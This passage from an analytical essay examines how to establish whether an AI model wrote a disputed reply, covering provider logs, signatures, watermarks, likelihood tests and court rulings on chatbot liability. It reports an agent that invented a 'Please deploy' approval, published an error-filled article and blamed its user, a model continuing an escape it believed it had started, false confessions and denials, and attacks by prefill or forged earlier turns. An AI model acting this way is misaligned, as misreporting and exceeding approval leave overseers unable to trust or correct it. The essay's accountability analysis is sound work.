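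The model has the least evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to detect most of the earlier turns that Wang and colleagues inserted, even though those were whole replies, and here only a number has changed. If the shop's instructions to the model include its returns policy, the false version is also what the model would normally have written.

### Copies on the provider's server

OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default, and developers can look it up in a dashboard or retrieve it with a program. This copy comes from the company that ran the model, so it doesn't depend on the shop's honesty. It would have settled the argument in the first month, but after two months it is gone unless the shop attached the response to one of OpenAI's conversation objects, which have no 30-day limit. A developer can also switch storage off. The account belongs to the shop, so the customer would need the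 shop's cooperation or a court order to see the record.

Anthropic's arrangements are less useful for this purpose. The company designed its short-lived server-side conversations to make requests smaller and faster, and they are gone long before a dispute like this one begins. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company must retain data for 30 days for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. That doesn't by itself give customers a way to get the data. Large organisations can retrieve their members' chats through a separate compliance interface, but they can also delete chats through it.

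A shop could catch changes in its own records with a tool that Anthropic built to help developers save money. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes how the company's server compares a request with the previous one and reports where they first differ. Developers use this to find out why they are paying full price for text that should have been cached. The tool can identify an edited message as the cause, but only if the developer has turned the comparison on.

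Anthropic doesn't accept prefills on models after Claude 4.5, so if one of these models produced the latest reply, the developer can't have supplied its opening words through the public interface. The restriction doesn't cover earlier assistant turns or any changes the shop later makes to its database.

### Encrypted reasoning and what came before it

The developer receives Claude's full reasoning encrypted in a field called a signature. The developer sends the signature back with the next message, and Anthropic's server uses it to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. When the model is using tools, Gemini 3 rejects requests that omit the signature.

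On its newest models, Anthropic also checks the text that came before the reasoning. If the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message has changed since Claude produced a block of reasoning, the server returns an error. Developers can have the server drop the block instead, and the response then lists what the server dropped. Since 9 November 2026, this *prefix check* has covered every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since the end of August.

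Suppose that, after the reply about the jacket, the customer had asked about a refund and Claude had reasoned about that too. If the shop's program later returned the refund reasoning together with the altered reply, the check would fail, and Anthropic's server would detect a change of one number.

This protection is real but limited. The check can't verify the visible text of the most recent reply, because that text comes after the reply's reasoning. It compares each reasoning block with the history Claude had when it produced that block, and that history may already have contained words Claude never wrote. Outside tool use, developers may leave out old reasoning, and then the server has nothing to check. According to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, enforcement for Claude Fable 5.1 also depends on which provider handles the request.

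These gaps make sense given the check's purpose. Anthropic's help article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that the company wants to hinder *distillation*, the training of one model on another's output. People had been able to make Claude print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by changing the conversation before it. Anthropic wasn't trying to certify transcripts for third parties. The article also gives several innocent reasons for changing earlier turns, such as compaction and automatic reminders, so a failed check is weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

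### Signed transcripts and chained logs

A provider could sign the whole exchange instead. Its server would compute a *hash* of the model's name, its input and its output. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. The server would then sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, without the provider's help. In the jacket dispute, the signature would be valid for the reply with "90" but not for the one with "30".

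Such a signature would distinguish input from output, which a role tag can't do. If the developer had written some of the earlier assistant turns, the signed record would show them as input, but the signature wouldn't make them genuine. It also wouldn't reveal whether somebody had withheld forty-nine other signed replies to the same question.

To make missing entries visible, the keeper of a log can chain them together:

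hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th message, H computes the hash, and ‖ joins the two pieces. Each hash depends on its own message and all the earlier ones, so changing or removing the third message changes every hash from the third onwards. An outsider who had already saved one of those hashes would notice the change. Without an outside copy, the chain proves little, because the shop could change the message and recompute the hashes.

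A chained log also preserves any mistake made when an entry was written. Claude Code mistook scheduled messages for keyboard input, and a tamper-evident log of those messages would have preserved the wrong label. A useful log therefore has to hold both the model's raw output and the surrounding software's interpretation of it.

### A trace of the draw

A watermark leaves a trace of the software's draw in the words themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Aaronson's version is the easiest to follow. A secret key and the last few words determine a number rᵥ between 0 and 1 for each candidate word v. The software then picks the word with the largest value of

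rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the probability the model gave that word. To anyone without the key, the choices look like ordinary random draws with the model's own probabilities. Somebody who has the key can recompute r for every word in a text and take the average.

In text written without the key, r averages 0.5. Where the model had two equally likely words, it took the one with the higher r, and the chosen words average about 0.67. Over several hundred such choices, the difference becomes unmistakable. Where only one word fits, the key has no influence, so r averages 0.5 again. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's most famous work, where the word after "Principia" is effectively fixed.

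A watermark is therefore much better evidence about an essay than about a returns policy. The reply about the jacket is a single short sentence, and changing "90" to "30" would leave nearly all of its words in place, so both versions would probably get about the same watermark score.

Even a clear result shows only that Claude was probably involved in the text at some point, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. The mark contains no information about the user or the chat. If somebody copied a watermarked paragraph from one conversation into the assistant's turn of another, the mark would be copied too, and detecting it wouldn't show that Claude wrote the paragraph in that turn.

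A missing mark is ambiguous too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons Claude's text might lack one, including that the passage is short, a translation or from an older model. If an essay is long, unedited and supposedly from a supported model, a missing mark would be fair evidence that Claude didn't write those exact words. The customer couldn't run the test, however, because Anthropic offers its text detector only to certain organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some business customers.

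### Running the model again

Someone with access to the model could also give it the same conversation and measure how likely it was to produce each version of the reply. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 95% at that point and "90" 4%. These numbers are invented, but a model with the policy in its instructions might well behave like this. The test would then favour the shop's version by about 24 to 1, even though that version is false.

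The test went wrong because it measured what the model usually writes, while the dispute is about what it wrote once. If 10,000 customers asked the same question, about 400 of them would really receive the wrong answer, and each of their screenshots would look suspicious. To decide between the two stories, a judge would also need to estimate how often a shop changes such a reply (a) and how often a customer fakes one (b):

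odds in favour of the customer = (4% × a) / (95% × b)

If shops are as likely to change a wrong answer as customers are to fake a screenshot, the odds are about 24 to 1 against the customer. If shops would change one wrong answer in ten and customers would fake one screenshot in a thousand, the odds are about 4 to 1 in the customer's favour. Rerunning the model supplies the two percentages, but it doesn't show how often shops change answers or customers fake screenshots.

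Even over a long text, high likelihood under a model can't prove that the model wrote it, because a good imitator will also produce likely text, and so will anyone who writes down the obvious answer.

A likelihood test can sometimes rule out the model as the author. For its recent models, Anthropic's software samples only from the most likely words that together make up 99% of the probability, and developers can't change this setting. A word outside that group in the same context can't have been sampled. Rounding differences between runs would leave some doubt about words close to the cut-off, but several words far outside it would be hard to explain if the model had written the reply.

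The test requires exactly the same context, including the hidden reasoning. If Claude had reached 90 days by misreading the policy in its reasoning, "90" might have been nearly certain by the time it answered. An outsider can't supply that reasoning as readable text. On several of the newest models, the encrypted version works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. If an investigator replays the conversation in an unlinked account, the server drops the reasoning without an error, and Claude answers without it. Providers also withdraw models, as Anthropic has done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms.

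### Duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider (under Article 19) and organisations that use the system (under Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. OpenAI stores a response for only 30 days by default, so a company with this duty can't rely on OpenAI's copy alone.

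These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's separate duty to mark AI-generated text, which led Anthropic to adopt its watermark, took effect in August 2026, with a transition period for older systems.

The record-keeping articles probably would not have helped the customer with the jacket, because a shop's returns assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The articles require logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they do not generally require a word-for-word transcript. A log could therefore comply without showing whether the model wrote "30" or "90".

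### The New York Times and OpenAI

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied two months later that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had put parts of the articles into its prompts. The dispute over these examples was therefore mostly about what the excerpts left out. What a near-perfect copy shows depends on whether it followed an ordinary question or was the best of thousands of attempts to complete an article the user had begun.

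OpenAI's logs could show what ordinary users received, but OpenAI routinely deleted some of them. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to save new logs ended that September.

The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations in which ChatGPT copied nothing were also relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

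## Who should answer for words a model appears to have said?

Even with a perfect record of who wrote what, we would still have to decide who should answer for it. "Accountability" covers three separate questions: who caused the words, who is legally liable if they do harm, and who is *answerable*, meaning able to explain the words, correct them and take them back. When someone makes a promise in their own name, that person is usually the answer to all three. With a chatbot, a model may generate a false promise, a company may owe money because of it, and an employee who never saw the conversation may have to apologise.

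### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but didn't get the refund.

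In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024). Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. None of these conditions depends on what the airline's chatbot intended or understood.

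Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

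The tribunal could decide who was liable without finding out how the chatbot produced the words. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved. Nobody disputed that the words were the chatbot's, because Moffatt had a screenshot and an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". If the airline had called the screenshot a fake, as the shop did in the dispute over the jacket, Rivers would first have had to decide whether it was genuine.

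The decision has limited weight as a precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

### Later rulings

In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, after they falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. The summaries had confused the publishers with other companies and included connections found in none of the linked sources. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this,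 much as Rivers had. The ruling is only a temporary injunction.

American courts have been harder to predict, partly because defamation law protects speech about public figures. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had linked to fraud and embezzlement. OpenAI had warned the reader that ChatGPT's answers might be inaccurate, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this output would probably be false.

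The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google, at least for now. His complaint lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that they are true. Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that.

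Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by particular people at Google who were responsible for publishing the statements. The model's "knowledge" won't count. He says he sent Google's legal department two letters before the first of the 22 statements. If he did, people there had a warning, which could matter a great deal.

Whether a company has a legal defence can also depend on who wrote the words. Section 230, an American law, generally shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. If so, a company could be liable for a sentence its model generated but not for the same sentence typed by a user.

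### Four ways to get the same words

The rulings mostly concern genuine replies, in which the model generated every word. The table adds three cases in which the record is misleading or someone else contributed to the text.

| Case | Company that trained the model | Company that deployed it | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine reply | Trained the model | Chose the model, wrote its instructions and displayed the reply | Asked the question | Generated every word |
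| A prefilled reply that the model continued | Trained the model to continue text and allowed prefills | Usually wrote the opening | Asked the question | Generated the rest |
| A forged earlier turn | Accepted a history without checking who wrote it | Forged the turn, or let somebody else change the record | Possibly forged the turn | Generated none of the turn, but all of the next reply |
| An instruction that the model credited to the user | Trained the model, and sometimes supplied the harness | Decided what the agent could do without approval | Set the original task | Wrote the instruction, followed it and named the wrong author |

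When the words are **a genuine reply**, the user may have contributed more than a simple question. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson responded to Starbuck's lawsuit by saying that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading. Someone who coaxes out a falsehood, knows it is false and tells nobody has hardly been misled. If they publish it as fact, they have caused much of the harm. Moffatt, by contrast, asked only the sort of question the chatbot was there to answer.

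When **a model continues a prefill**, a few inserted words can determine the rest of the reply. One way to measure their influence is to run the same request many times with and without them:

effect of the prefill = share of harmful replies with it − share without it

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time with the prefill and 2% without it. The prefill raises the rate by 88 percentage points, but this doesn't make its writer 88% responsible, because a better-trained model might have refused to continue. In tests by Wang and colleagues, recent models declined to continue planted misconduct far more often than an older one did. The prefill and the training can both be necessary for the same harmful reply, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't show how to divide the blame between them.

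A customer usually can't tell which words in a reply the company wrote and which the model wrote. On Rivers's reasoning, this shouldn't affect liability, since the company is responsible for the whole reply. But only someone who knows about the prefill can explain why the reply began as it did.

Liability for a forged earlier turn should depend on who forged it. If the shop's program inserted a false returns policy and displayed it to customers, the shop is as responsible as if it had posted the policy on an ordinary web page. A customer who forged the policy to get a refund didn't rely on anything the shop told them. If an intruder changed the record, the shop may still have been careless about security.

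The model may then repeat the forged claim. If it replies, "As I said, you have 90 days," it has now generated a false statement itself. The forger caused that statement, but so did the model, by accepting the record, and the company, by letting the model answer without checking the policy.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a model credits its own instruction to the user, because the model itself misreports what happened. Claude wrote "Please deploy", published an error-filled article and told its user, Dwyer, that the instruction was his. Dwyer had also contributed. He had set the agent up, had told such agents how to deploy his sites, and had been running them for months with their permission checks switched off. An approval step might have stopped the deployment, but leaving it out didn't make the instruction his.

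Claude then corrected the errors and republished the article, while still denying that it had written the instruction. So a model can fix a mistake without correctly identifying who made it. But to explain the mistake, Dwyer would have needed the raw log.

### Asking the model to explain itself

People who get a strange reply from a model often ask it to explain. Starbuck's complaint relies on several such exchanges. According to the complaint, Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users and to an engineered bias meant to damage people Google's executives disagreed with politically.

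Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to accept that its AI routinely makes things up about him, but also to trust what the AI said about doing so. Adams nevertheless let both admissions stand for the time being. The number would be right only if the AI tracked its users, counted the false statements correctly and answered without Starbuck having manipulated it. The admission of bias would be right only if the AI could review and understand its own design. Adams wouldn't rule these possibilities out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

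A model has no memory of its conversations with other people, so it could have had an accurate count of those who received false statements only if Google's software had supplied the figure or given the model access to a database, which is unlikely. Google's records could show whether that happened. The exactness of 2,843,917 is no reason to trust it, because a model can produce a precise number as easily as a round one.

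The admission of bias is even weaker. A model doesn't remember any meetings where people planned its training. Its training data may include articles that accuse technology companies of political bias, and a pointed question could make a similar accusation the most likely answer.

How much a confession should count depends on how often the model would make the same confession if it were false:

strength of the evidence = P(confession, if true) / P(confession, if false)

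Suppose a model would confess 80% of the time when guilty and 60% of the time when innocent. Its confession would then raise the odds of guilt by only a third. Research gives reason to expect that models would often confess when innocent. Claude Opus 4.1 invented reasons for a word that Lindsey had inserted into its turn, and a typical model in Wu's tests abandoned a choice it had actually made when put under pressure.

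The same formula applies to denials. One model's denial, "Ha, no that was your message!", was false even though the record was in its context window when it answered. Some models also wrongly claim or disown replies often enough that neither a claim nor a denial can settle a dispute over authorship.

In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh called Starbuck's use of the admissions a red herring. He argued that an AI's statements about the facts and law are neither "admissions" by its maker nor evidence of what the facts and law are.

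A company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells people, including the harm a false statement does, even if the statement is not a reliable account of the company's affairs. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whose essay Heaton summarises, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. American courts often allow an employee's statement about their job as evidence against the employer, so one could argue that a chatbot's confession should count against its company too. But employees' statements are useful partly because employees tend to know what happened at work.

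A model's explanation can still help an investigator who treats it as a lead. If an agent says it deployed a site because someone approved the deployment in a particular message, the investigator can find that message in the log and see who sent it. An answer about what executives wanted would give the investigator much less to check.

### Should a model stand by its turns?

Users have good reason to want a model to stand by what appears under its name. Moffatt booked flights relying on one reply. If a chatbot could answer the later refund request with "I didn't write that", customers would have to keep proving what it had told them. Long tasks would also become difficult, because each step depends on decisions made earlier in the conversation.

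If a model always stands by its earlier turns, anyone who can write an assistant turn can exploit it. An attacker only has to invent a message in which the assistant agreed to something harmful, then ask the model to continue. Claude Opus 4's tendency to continue an escape it believed it had already begun is an example of a model sticking too closely to what it appears to have done before.

If a model can disown any text that seems foreign to it, it could also disown its real mistakes, even without being dishonest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a warning about prefills made Claude Opus 4.5 depart more often even from genuine earlier turns. If a denial excused a model or its company, developers would also have an incentive to train models that deny authorship more often. A company could then repeat Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself, while the chatbot denied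 responsibility too.

A model can avoid much of this conflict by correcting a message without first determining who wrote it. In the jacket dispute, it could reply that the earlier message gives 90 days, that the policy in its context gives 30, and that a member of staff should decide which applies. This reply would be appropriate whether the earlier message was genuine, forged or partly prefilled. If a request is harmful, the model could decline to continue for the same reasons it would have declined to begin.

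However, a correction can't undo a promise that someone has already relied on. Moffatt had bought the tickets by the time Air Canada pointed to the right page. The company should decide whether to honour the promise, and a model shouldn't be able to decide for it by retracting the promise in the next turn.

### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals with text of doubtful origin mainly by limiting its authority. The 2024 version told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In February 2025, the Spec ranked "untrusted text" last in its order of authority, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026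 version.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks assistant messages below user messages, so a forged assistant turn shouldn't be able to overrule the user. But the ranking only determines which instructions the model should follow. If the forged turn contains a false claim instead of an instruction, such as a made-up returns policy, the model can obey every rule about authority and still repeat the claim.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in OpenAI's new Spec includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. Applied to authorship, this would favour "I can't tell whether I wrote that" over a confident claim or denial. The Spec also has a new section on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. This makes correct attribution more important, because an approval the model invented would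 be false evidence of the user's wishes.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that its model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about users who might change their minds on reflection, but an agent that invents an approval by answering its own question with "Please deploy" literally makes the same mistake. The agents that did this ran on Claude, so OpenAI's rules don't apply to them. Even for OpenAI's own models, the Spec is an aim. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

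In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic relies less on rules. It focuses on the considerations Claude should weigh, and aims for Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself. Claude's situation includes callers who can write its earlier turns, as Anthropic openly tells developers. A model that understood this would treat its apparent earlier turns as evidence that could be wrong. But a well-imitated turn gives Claude very little basis for judging who wrote it.

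### Answering without remembering

One might object that a model can't be fully answerable, however good its judgment, because answerability requires an agent with a continuing memory. In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied responsibility to consciousness of one's past actions. People who answer for something they said can usually recall it, give their reasons, bear the consequences and apply the lesson in their next conversation. By default, a model that apologises in one chat has no memory of that chat in the next.

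Memory features don't fully meet this objection. If the software saves notes about past conversations and inserts them into new ones, the model receives more text that somebody could have edited. It would then have to work out whether its memories were genuine, much as it does with its earlier turns.

Locke also observed that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they don't remember it, because the act can be proved against them and the lack of memory can't be proved in their favour. Similarly, an institution doesn't need memory to answer for its past. The Air Canada representative who replied to Moffatt hadn't written the chatbot's message and didn't need to remember the conversation. The representative had the screenshot, admitted that the words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. No chatbot could have done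 all of this alone, because updating it and paying compensation were up to the company.

Institutions don't always answer well, though. According to Starbuck's complaint, a Google employee took up his case in December 2023 and wrote to him about two months later that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before. Besides a record of complaints, a company needs people with the authority to act on them.

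The law can give companies a reason to keep such records. Rivers noted that when a party fails to produce relevant evidence without adequately explaining why, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. Air Canada was in the best position to show what the bereavement fare would have been, but it produced nothing, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 for each flight. The same reasoning could help the customer with the jacket if the shop failed to produce the original reply. But the shop might have an adequate explanation, for example that its provider had deleted the only untouched copy after 30 days.
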